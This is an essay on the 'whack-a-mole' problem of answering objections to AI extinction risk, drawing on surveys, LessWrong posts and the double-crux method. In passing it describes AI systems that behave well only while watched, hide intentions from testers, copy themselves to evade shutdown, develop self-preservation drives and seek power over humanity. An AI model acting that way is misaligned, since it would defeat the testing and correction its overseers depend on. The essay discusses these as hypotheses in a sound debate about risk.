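# The whack-a-mole problem of answering objections to AI risk one at a time

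## The argument for AI extinction risk and the places where people reject it

The case that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is an argument with several steps, and the people who reject it disagree about which step is wrong. One person thinks that nobody will build such AI for a century, while another expects it within ten years but trusts its builders to control it. Answering the first person's objection doesn't address the second's, and the first, having lost the point about dates, often raises a new one. Because the discussion seems never to end, this is called the whack-a-mole problem, after the arcade game in which a player hammers down one plastic mole and another pops up elsewhere.

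A few terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at all significant cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A skeptic is someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, for whatever reason. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

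People use that last term for different outcomes and different dates. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI only holds political control, and they look ahead a few thousand years. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was instead about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. A P(doom) of 5 percent means little unless the person giving it specifies the outcome and the deadline.

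The dispute continues. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. A month earlier, the mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he did not really know how worried he ought to be. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That is a higher probability of a worse outcome in a shorter time than the median expert gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, which was 5 percent for the lesser catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress.

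### The argument as a chain

The shortest version comes from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about AI for many years. People will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. Most newcomers want the second half spelled out, and five steps are enough to do it:

1. People will build AGI.
2. AI systems will go on to far exceed human abilities.
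3. Those systems will have goals that nobody intended.
4. They will be able to overpower humanity.
5. Nothing will stop them in time.

For the first link, advocates point to the money and talent going into AI and to how predictably its accuracy has improved as developers used more computing power for training. Doubters reply that fresh human text to train on is running short, or that making language models bigger will not give them the ability to plan. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these objections bear more on the next few decades than on the next few thousand years. Even people who accept the link in principle differ over dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports spring 2026 forecasts of when an AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered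 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

The usual argument for the second link is recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems are about as good as people at AI research, they can do that research themselves, and each gain in their ability speeds up the next. A critic can reply that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, which may not form a single quantity that keeps growing. Cappelen and colleagues present this reply but argue that humanity may be in danger even if it is correct, because millions of roughly human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons could be a sufficient threat. The argument for extinction risk may therefore not need a claim as strong as the second link.

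Two ideas support the third link. The first is orthogonality, the thesis that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, so a smarter machine need not be a kinder one. The second is a practical difficulty with training, which MIRI discusses at length. Developers can correct a system only while its mistakes are survivable. They then have to trust that what it learned carries over to situations that will look quite different from training, where a mistake would be fatal.

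The standard explanation for why such a machine would turn on people is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more ability and nobody in a position to interfere. In the stock example, a machine that wants only paperclips bears people no malice but could make paperclips out of their atoms. A machine that seeks power may not get it, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) separates the two. One premise is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways that do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The next is that some of that power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power. A skeptic can accept the first premise and reject the second, and would then expect expensive disasters that leave people in charge.

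The fifth link concerns how people would react. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everyone, so MIRI argues that the first attempt at a dangerous level of ability has to succeed. Competition makes it hard to stop beforehand, because a ban protects people only if every capable developer follows it, and each has something to gain by continuing.

Other writers divide the same argument differently. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents it in four steps, starting with the claim that humans will build systems that pursue goals on their own. Carlsmith uses six premises. In 2022 he put the chance that all six hold, with an existential catastrophe by 2070, at about 5 percent, but called that figure highly unstable. Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does,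 it will destroy humanity. They then ask how people might survive. Science may hit a barrier, humanity may ban the research, the machines' goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The number of steps is largely a matter of presentation, though more steps give a skeptic more places to object.

### Eleven places to get off

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts his own P(doom) at roughly 50 percent (all of humanity killed within our lifetimes), has made the finer cut into a debating tool. He calls it the Doom Train. The passenger rides towards the conclusion that AI will probably destroy humanity, and each stop is a claim that would justify getting off. Shapira tells skeptics that they must accept at least one of the claims. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, lists eleven of them. Liam Robins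 is a mathematics student who took the ride on Shapira's show and has put a probability on each stop. With a gloss on each, they are:

1. "AGI isn't coming soon." Any danger lies far enough off to leave time to prepare.
2. "Artificial intelligence can't go far beyond human intelligence." The best human minds are already near the ceiling.
3. "AI won't be a physical threat." It is code on a computer, and somebody can unplug the computer.
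4. "Intelligence yields moral goodness." A mind clever enough to outwit everyone would also see what is right, and would want to do it.
5. "We have a safe AI development process." Robins takes this to mean that people would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it.
6. "AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace." Society will have time to react as trouble appears.
7. "AI won't try to conquer the universe." It may have no goals of its own, or goals that suit people without any special effort, or modest ones.
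8. "Superalignment is a tractable problem." Superalignment is the alignment of a superintelligence, and on this view engineers can manage it with enough work.
9. "Once we solve superalignment, we'll enjoy peace." No dictator will misuse an obedient superintelligence, and rival ones will not go to war.
10. "Unaligned ASI will spare us." ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which might keep people alive to trade with them or to study them.
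11. "AI doomerism is bad epistemology." The fault lies in the reasoning, for instance in giving a probability to an event without precedent.

Most of these claims fit the chain easily. Claims 1 and 2 contradict the first two links, claims 4, 7 and 8 are reasons to doubt the third, claim 3 is a reason to doubt the fourth, and claims 5 and 6 are reasons to doubt the fifth. Claims 9, 10 and 11 fit less easily. Someone who accepts claim 10 can grant all five links and still reject the conclusion of extinction, because the chain assumes without stating it that a machine able to overpower humanity would go on to kill it. Claim 9 isn't enough by itself to reject the conclusion, because the peace it predicts depends on someone solving superalignment. Claim 11 doesn't contradict any particular link.

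Eleven is an arbitrary number of objections. Doom Debates ran an episode with 83 stops in June 2025, and in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira told Robins that a really good analysis might have 11,000. He also warned listeners against treating the stops as strictly independent events. His rule that every skeptic has to get off somewhere doesn't strictly hold, since a person could give each objection a modest chance of being true, endorse none of them, and still think extinction unlikely. The rule is still a useful prompt because it gets people to say where they disagree, and they turn out to disagree in different places.

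### Which objection to answer first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, ran into this problem when writing his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to be fatal. He says at the start that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed. He found that readers had different ideas of why AGI would be survivable, and each wanted him to begin with a different point, which they thought was obviously the key one. Some became loudly upset when he began somewhere else. He eventually gave up looking for the right order and published a list he described as poorly organised.

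This is an advocate's account of his own readers' complaints, so it isn't neutral, but the eleven claims make it easy to believe. An essay that opens with the speed of AI progress will bore a reader who stops at claim 8, while one that opens with the difficulty of alignment will seem premature to a reader who stops at claim 1. MIRI's later version of the essay drops the complaint and puts the two-line argument at the top. That helps newcomers but does little for anyone who doubts the first line, because the document is, by its own description, about the second.

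Yudkowsky was describing a crowd in which many people each hold perhaps one objection. Shapira met such a crowd in June 2025 at Manifest, a conference popular with forecasters, where he went through the stops with the audience to find out where people got off and tried to persuade them to get back on. The problem can also arise with a single skeptic who has many objections. Later that month, Shapira debated the political commentator Richard Hanania. The episode notes for Doom Debates' *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* list seven reasons for doubt: intelligence brings diminishing returns, alignment will be relatively trivial, AI will seek power only if someone programs it to, it will be benevolent, it will negotiate with humans, several superintelligences will keep each other in check, and the people who worry have misunderstood what intelligence is. The two men spent more than forty minutes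 on them.

An invented example shows both forms. Nora is giving a talk on AI risk at a public library when Tom says, "This is a hundred years away." Nora describes the recent pace of progress, and Tom concedes that it might be twenty. "You've just spent ten minutes on something I already believed," says Iris, another member of the audience. "I think the companies will test these things properly before releasing them." Nora turns to testing and explains why a system might behave well only while someone is watching it. While Iris thinks this over, Tom says, "But it's a program. Somebody can pull the plug." Nora explains that copies of the program could be running on thousands of machines. Tom then asks why it would want to hurt us in the first place.

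The whole evening probably feels the same to Nora, but she could have done something about Iris. If she had asked everyone at the start what they doubted, she would at least have known that Tom was worried about the date and Iris about testing, though one of them would still have had to wait. A better order would not have helped much with Tom. He has now raised three objections, and Nora can't tell from what he has said whether he arrived with all three or thought of each new one after she answered the last.

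## How objections differ from person to person

Nora could have asked her audience what they doubted, but someone who writes for strangers has to guess which objections they hold and how common each one is. There is a good catalogue of the possible objections, but little evidence of how many people hold each one.

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, covers much of the same ground as the eleven Doom Train claims but sorts the positions into five groups with made-up names. Most of the positions reject one step of the usual argument for AI risk and accept the rest.

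| Group | What its members deny | What they can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzlers | People will build a superintelligence before something else ends civilisation | Such a machine would be dangerous |
| How-skeptics | A superintelligence could take over or destroy the world | People will build one, and it might want to |
| Why-skeptics | A superintelligence would want to take over or destroy the world | People will build one, and it would be able to |
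| Solvabilists | The danger will still be unsolved when it matters | A carelessly built superintelligence would be fatal |
| Anthropociders | A takeover by AI would be a bad thing | Every factual step in the argument |

People in the same group can disagree sharply. Fizzlers include dualists, who believe that no physical machine can produce a mind; "when-skeptics", who think superintelligence is possible but expect shortages of data, money or ideas to delay it for a very long time; and "apocalyptists", who expect a war or an engineered disease to end civilisation before AI could. Evidence of fast progress bears directly on the when-skeptic's view. A dualist can accept all of it and reply that machines are getting better at something other than thinking. An apocalyptist cares only whether progress is fast enough for AI to become a threat before the other catastrophe happens.

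The other groups are just as mixed. One How-skeptic may trust that people could switch a dangerous AI off, while another argues that the most intelligent people don't run the world. A Why-skeptic may hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the true morality and adopt it, or that a superintelligence would leave Earth and never trouble anyone again. Some Solvabilists expect AI systems to solve alignment, while others expect people to raise their own intelligence until the gap between them and AI is no longer dangerous. Anthropociders are an odd inclusion because they need not be skeptics. They may fully expect AI to replace humanity and regard that as progress. Facts about AI won't settle the dispute with them because it is about values.

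### Answers that assume what someone else disputes

Tom was speaking as a How-skeptic when he said that somebody could pull the plug. Nora's reply about copies assumes that a superintelligence will exist, which Fizzlers deny, and that it will mind being switched off, which Why-skeptics deny. Members of either group may find nothing wrong with her answer and still feel that she skipped the important part.

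An answer to one person's objection can even strengthen another's. Telling a Solvabilist that nobody really understands what goes on inside a modern AI system gives a when-skeptic a reason to think that engineers who understand so little must be a long way from superintelligence. Telling a when-skeptic how smooth and predictable progress has been will encourage anyone who expects to see trouble coming and deal with it. Both answers may be correct, and a careful advocate can reconcile them, but doing so takes longer than the two minutes an audience usually allows.

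The groups also overlap. Some Fizzlers argue that superintelligence can't exist because human intelligence is already near the ceiling, and some How-skeptics use the same idea to argue that superintelligence couldn't do much. People also combine positions. Someone might doubt extinction because they think that superintelligence is fairly far off and that alignment is fairly easy. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* allows for such mixtures but adds that many skeptics rest their view on a single sub-issue. It gives no figures for that claim, and the polling it cites suggests that plenty of people have more than one reason.

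### What the public says

The best of that polling is a March 2023 survey reported in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023). It asked a nationally representative sample of 2,003 British adults for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. About half of those with an opinion put it below 1 in 100. When asked why, 61 percent of these doubters said that other factors were more likely to destroy human civilisation, and only 12 percent said that nobody would develop advanced AI in the next century. The taxonomy takes two further figures from the same poll: 34 percent didn't believe that AI would be able to defeat humanity, and 35 percent didn't believe that it would want to. The four figures add up to 142 percent, so some people must have given more than one answer.

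The most popular answer in the poll was that other factors are *more likely* than AI to destroy civilisation. It is also the least informative, because a person can think nuclear war is more likely than extinction by AI without having any opinion about which step in the argument fails. The taxonomy treats this answer as a belief that something else will destroy civilisation first, which would mean that most of these doubters expect civilisation to be destroyed.

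Americans answered in much the same way when they could use their own words. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers recruited 1,101 people online in 2023 and showed them a sentence from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation. According to that sentence, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, and one explanation could count under several headings:

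- Other problems matter more: 36 percent.
- AI will not cause extinction: 23.4 percent.
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6 percent.
- AI will stay under human control: 8.8 percent.
- AI has benefits: 8.8 percent.
- AI isn't capable of such harm, usually because it lacks feelings or sentience: 5 percent.
- The fear comes from science fiction: 2.9 percent.

Few of these people objected to a particular step in the argument. The sentence invited a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which many respondents rejected. A person could reject it and still think the risk serious. Many of those who said that AI would not cause extinction gave no reason, which leaves an advocate with nothing to answer. Others reasoned that because today's AI can't kill everyone, nobody needs to worry now. They may have assumed that there would be time to react. Some objections that advocates put a lot of effort into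 hardly came up, and only two people out of 342 mentioned that AI has no body.

No published survey seems to have measured how often skeptics in a representative sample raise each objection first. The British sample was representative, but its percentages overlap, so they don't show which reason came first. Rethink Priorities recorded the reasons people gave unprompted, but it didn't weight the answers to match the population, and it asked about a statement on priorities rather than the argument that AI could cause extinction. Advocates who claim to know the most common first objection are therefore probably generalising from their own conversations.

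### What AI researchers say

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and put the argument to them in stages. Three-quarters said at some point during the interview that AGI would arrive eventually. Those who thought it never would most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. When Gates suggested that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous, their objections varied. Some researchers expected engineers to solve the problem during normal development, or expected testing to catch it. Others pointed out that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either, or thought that imperfect alignment would be good enough.

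However, their answers were somewhat correlated. Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were more likely to expect AGI at some point, even though that argument is about what AGI would do, not whether anyone will build it. This is only a hint of a shared outlook behind separate objections, because Gates did not ask everyone every question and sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to frustrate the person.

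For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used a language model to pull the main objections out of 42 of the Gates transcripts, reworked them into nine statements, and asked AI experts how far they agreed with each. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly ten people were AI safety researchers. Before reading anything further, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37 percent that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The survey defined AGI as a system better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than matching people in general.

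Field concludes that experts hold two worldviews. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that it will have no goals, that an off switch will work, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wants researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

The data support a weaker claim. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the links are also close to automatic. "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" is a conclusion that skeptics of any kind will probably share, so it will correlate with almost every objection. The link between AI having no goals and having an off switch is more interesting, because someone could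 easily believe one without the other. The two camps also overlap. Of Field's respondents, 43 percent called the risks overstated and 77 percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Because Field started with the most common objections, the survey could not show how many rarer ones there are.

Objections seem to be somewhat correlated. Someone who regards AI as a tool is more likely to believe that people could switch it off if something went wrong, but not everyone who holds the first view holds the second, and asking takes little time.

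A person's workplace may matter as well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 long interviews about automated AI research and recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading AI companies regularly discussed these topics with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to. Academics were consistently skeptical. Two suggested explanations are that company researchers work closer to the most capable systems and that the two cultures reward different attitudes. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations, and Field found no such divide between academia and industry at large. If anything, industry respondents were a little more willing to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5 against 3.27 for academics. But there were fewer than twenty industry respondents, and people in industry don't necessarily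 work at or near a leading AI company.

### How much of it is unfamiliarity

Advocates often suspect that skeptics haven't heard the arguments, and Field's survey gives this some support. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 percent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight reasonably well, 15 percent thought an AI can always be turned off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

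Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains only part of why people object to AI risk. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because of their job and probably chose the job because they were worried. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is most of what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term well. Others knew the argument and were not persuaded by it, since 29 percent of those who knew the term still expected AIs to be tools without goals. In the Gates interviews, researchers who had already heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely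 to accept the argument for it.

If ignorance were the main obstacle, supplying the arguments should raise concern. Field tried this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect. Field reads this as evidence of firm worldviews, but it could equally reflect a weak test, since each text took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that stage, about 22 per text.

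Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an hour of live discussion in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. Both times, 89 people estimated the probability that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

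This result supports the unfamiliarity theory less than it appears to, because before the talk, people who had heard little gave estimates much like everyone else's. If unfamiliarity had been making people skeptical, the newcomers should have started lower. The audience was unusual, though. It had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was around 50 percent before Soares spoke. Some people may also have felt that they ought to answer more gloomily afterwards. Newcomers seem easier to persuade, at least for an evening, but it doesn't follow that people who remain skeptical have failed to understand something. The survey also didn't ask for reasons, so nobody can tell which arguments changed people's estimates.

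### Treating a crowd as one opponent

Skeptics vary so much that a person who argues with several of them will hear a sequence of objections whether or not any individual changes position. *Mob and Bailey* (Screwtape, 2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes the mistake that tends to follow, which is to treat the group as one person who keeps shifting position. The title plays on "motte and bailey", the trick of making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one once the challenger has gone. In Screwtape's example, Amy is discussing tautologies with Bob, who seems to be playing this trick on her because he is thoughtful in one line and insulting in the next. Screwtape then repeats the conversation but assigns the insults to a second person, Bella. The inconsistency disappears because Bob and Bella each hold a steady view.

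The same thing happens easily in an argument about AI. Imagine an online discussion in which Owen writes that language models only predict the next word and will never plan. Marta, who is worried about AI, describes systems that already carry out long tasks by themselves. Owen admits he was wrong about planning. Before Marta can reply, Leila writes, "Anything clever enough to outwit humanity would be clever enough to know that killing us is wrong."

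"So a minute ago it was too stupid to be dangerous," Marta writes, "and now it's too wise?"

Leila never said that AI was stupid, and Owen has said nothing about its morals. Owen did what Marta wanted when he looked at the evidence and publicly gave up his claim. She missed it because by then she was arguing with an imaginary person who had switched from Owen's opinion to Leila's. Owen has learned that admitting a mistake earns him a sneer, and Leila has to defend herself against a charge of inconsistency before anyone will discuss her point. Marta may also become less willing to concede anything, because, as Screwtape observes, a reasonable person starts to look like a decoy when a dozen strangers seize on every concession made to them.

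Polls can produce the same illusion. Suppose that 100 people doubt that AI will cause extinction. Fifty say that AGI is too far away, 30 that people will control it, and 20 that it will be kind. News of rapid progress then persuades 40 of the first 50, who stop being skeptics. Of the 60 who remain, 10 say AGI is too far away, 30 mention control and 20 mention kindness. Control has gone from 30 percent of skeptics to 50 percent and is now their most common reason. A commentator comparing the two polls could easily conclude that skeptics had lost the argument about timing and switched to objections about control, although nobody adopted a new objection. A survey can show whether individuals switch only if it follows the same people and asks for their reasons each time. Kestin and Soares followed the same people but asked them only for probabilities, confidence and priorities.

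Skeptics make this mistake about advocates too. One advocate calls extinction nearly certain, another says that even a 5 percent chance would justify caution, and a listener concludes that "the doomers" shrink their claims whenever someone challenges them. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, an earlier post that Screwtape builds on, warns that people who make this accusation may become unable to change their minds, because they can dismiss any sensible argument from the other side as a front for the silly one. The warning applies to both advocates and skeptics.

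Screwtape's remedy is to pick one person, ask exactly what they believe, discuss only that, and ignore everyone else until the conversation is over. Marta could have thanked Owen, asked whether planning had been his only doubt, and then turned to Leila. This works in person and, with some discipline, online. It is harder in a large crowd, where the people being ignored may take offence. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* gives the same explanation of the problem but offers no solution, since nobody can make a dozen strangers agree on a single position to defend.

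One reader asked Screwtape whose mind the post was meant to change if, as Screwtape insisted, nobody can argue with a group. Screwtape replied that an argument against one definite claim can persuade everyone who holds that claim for the same reason, and that a writer with a mixed audience should address each kind of reader separately. Another reader objected that a single person can be inconsistent, much as a mob can. Screwtape agreed that the remedy doesn't help against a single opponent who really does switch between two positions.

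## The objection people state and the reason that decides their view

Screwtape's remedy is for crowds, but Tom raised three objections by himself at Nora's library talk. Suppose Nora meets him for coffee the next day and asks where his doubts come from. He said "This is a hundred years away" because her first slide was about dates. He brought up the plug because it fits into one sentence and people usually nod. He thought of asking why AI would want to hurt us only when his other points were failing. He never mentioned what keeps him calm. People have been afraid of several new technologies in his lifetime, and each time somebody dealt with the worst problems before they got out of hand. He expects that to happen again.

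A deciding reason is one whose loss would considerably change a person's conclusion. Tom's is his trust that people will react in time, but his first objection was about the date. The two can be the same. A dualist who begins by saying that no machine can think is probably giving the deciding reason. But what people say first also depends on what they have just been talking about and which reason is easiest to put into words. A reason that someone finds while defending a view they already hold can't explain how they came to hold it, though it may support the view from then on. If Tom thinks about motives for a month, for example, he may decide that they matter most.

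The deciding reason is also called the "true rejection". In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote about people who dismissed his ideas on superintelligence and gave his lack of a PhD as the reason. Some advised him to come back when he had one. He doubted that a PhD would change their minds, because he thought they had usually judged the idea "strange" before they considered his qualifications, and the missing degree was just the easiest fault to name. He added that when critics complained about his lack of academic credentials, the institute that later became MIRI appointed a professor as director of research, and hardly anything changed.

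This is Yudkowsky's own account of people who disagreed with him. On a more generous reading, his lack of a PhD really could have been a deciding reason for them. In the comments on *Is That Your True Rejection?*, one reader pointed out that if doctoral training tends to make people give up a belief, someone's belief is stronger evidence when they still hold it after the training.

The simplest way to find out which reason decides someone's view is to ask, "If this point were settled against you, how far would your estimate move?" Suppose Tom puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 percent. He would raise it to 2 percent if he learned that AGI would arrive within ten years, and to 3 percent if he learned that nobody could switch it off. But he would raise it to 20 percent if he became convinced that companies and governments would carry on as before even after AI had killed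 thousands of people. Nora now knows that she doesn't need to argue with him about whether AI can be switched off.

Some people will give a small number every time. The first comment under Yudkowsky's essay objected that there need not be one true objection, because many factors can combine to produce an estimate. Someone who reached an estimate that way has no single deciding reason, and pressing them to name one will only make them invent one.

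### Why people misreport their reasons

People can answer Nora's question sincerely and still get it wrong. In a demonstration that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. They couldn't observe what had influenced their choice, so they gave the kind of reason that normally explains a choice of stockings. A skeptic who has to explain a doubt about AI may likewise give the kind of reason that people normally give for doubting a technology.

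The real reason may also be better than the one the person gives. Yudkowsky lists some reasons that are hard to share, including technical knowledge the other side lacks, intuitions that people struggle to put into words, and attitudes they absorb from their profession. An engineer who has watched prototypes fail for twenty years may have a good sense of how rarely anything works as planned. She can't easily turn that into an argument, so she says that computers only do what people program them to do. Nora can refute that claim in a minute without addressing the experience behind the engineer's view.

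Other reasons are awkward to admit. Few people will say in public that they doubt AI risk because their colleagues would laugh at them, or because they couldn't bear to believe it. Some advocates probably first took the danger seriously because people they admired did, and few of them would say so publicly either.

Nora still shouldn't ignore what Tom says. The accusation "That isn't your true rejection" is easy to make and nearly impossible to disprove. Even if it's bad practice to argue from a reason that doesn't decide your view, the reason may be correct, and it may decide the view of someone else in the room.

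### Double crux

A crux is a claim on which a person's conclusion depends, so that changing their mind about it would change the conclusion. Advocates have cruxes as well as skeptics. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux, in which two people who disagree look for one claim that is a crux for both. Iris, who told Nora that the companies would test AI properly before releasing it, could try it with her like this:

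1. They make the disagreement exact. "AI is dangerous" is no use, because they both agree with it. They settle on the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Nora says 30 percent and Iris says 2.
2. Each of them writes down, alone, the claims that would change her mind. Iris writes that tests will expose an AI system that behaves well only while someone is watching. If she learned that they won't, she would go up to 15 percent. Nora writes that the companies are racing one another and that tests will miss a system that hides its intentions. If she learned that tests reliably catch such systems, she would come down to 10 percent.
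3. They compare lists. Iris already believes that the companies are racing, so they won't get anywhere by discussing that. The claim about tests is on both lists, and they disagree about it. It is their double crux.
4. They turn the claim into something that somebody could check. Researchers could train some AI systems to hide a harmful habit, leave others alone, and see whether testers can tell which is which. Nora and Iris agree beforehand on the score that would count as reliable.
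5. They look for evidence. If there isn't any yet, or if they can't agree on what the experiment would show, they treat the claim about tests as their new disagreement and start again.

For her estimates to be consistent, Iris must be about 93 percent sure that the tests will work, while Nora gives them a 20 percent chance. If the tests work, Iris's estimate drops to 1 percent and Nora's to 10, which narrows the gap from 28 points to 9. If the tests fail, Iris's estimate rises to 15 percent and Nora's to 35, a gap of 20. Either result brings them closer, but they will still disagree because each has other reasons.

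The method needs two people who would rather find out who is right than win, and an hour or so without an audience. They also need to share a crux. The working paper *Why They Disagree* analyzes conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Evidence can settle a factual premise. Two people who mean different things by "AGI" have to agree on a definition first, and evidence won't help an Anthropocider and Nora agree on whether the end of humanity would be bad. The premises people state on a podcast aren't necessarily the ones that decide their views, so a sorted transcript can suggest where to look for a crux but can't confirm one.

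### Two months of looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what is probably the most thorough search for cruxes about AI so far. The study team recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts in a relevant field. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and explained their forecasts well. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the team expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

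For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups argued on a private forum about their forecasts of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year, roughly a hundredth of its 2022 output. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

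The median skeptic's probability rose from 0.1 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The arguments may have contributed little even to this modest convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change they would have seen without the project.

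Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group wrote down the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Spending the two months arguing that AGI is possible would therefore not have addressed their disagreement.

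The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. They judged each question by how much the answer would move a person's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer was. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to about 15.7 percent, because 0.35 × 28 plus 0.65 × 15.7 is about 20. This would have been one of the concerned group's best questions, but by the researchers' measure it would give Alice only about 2 percent of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

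The table gives the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 after each answer to five of the questions.

| Question, with a deadline of 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates? | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
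| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5 percent or more? | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 2% | 23.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Will the US economy grow by at least 4 percent a year on average? | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

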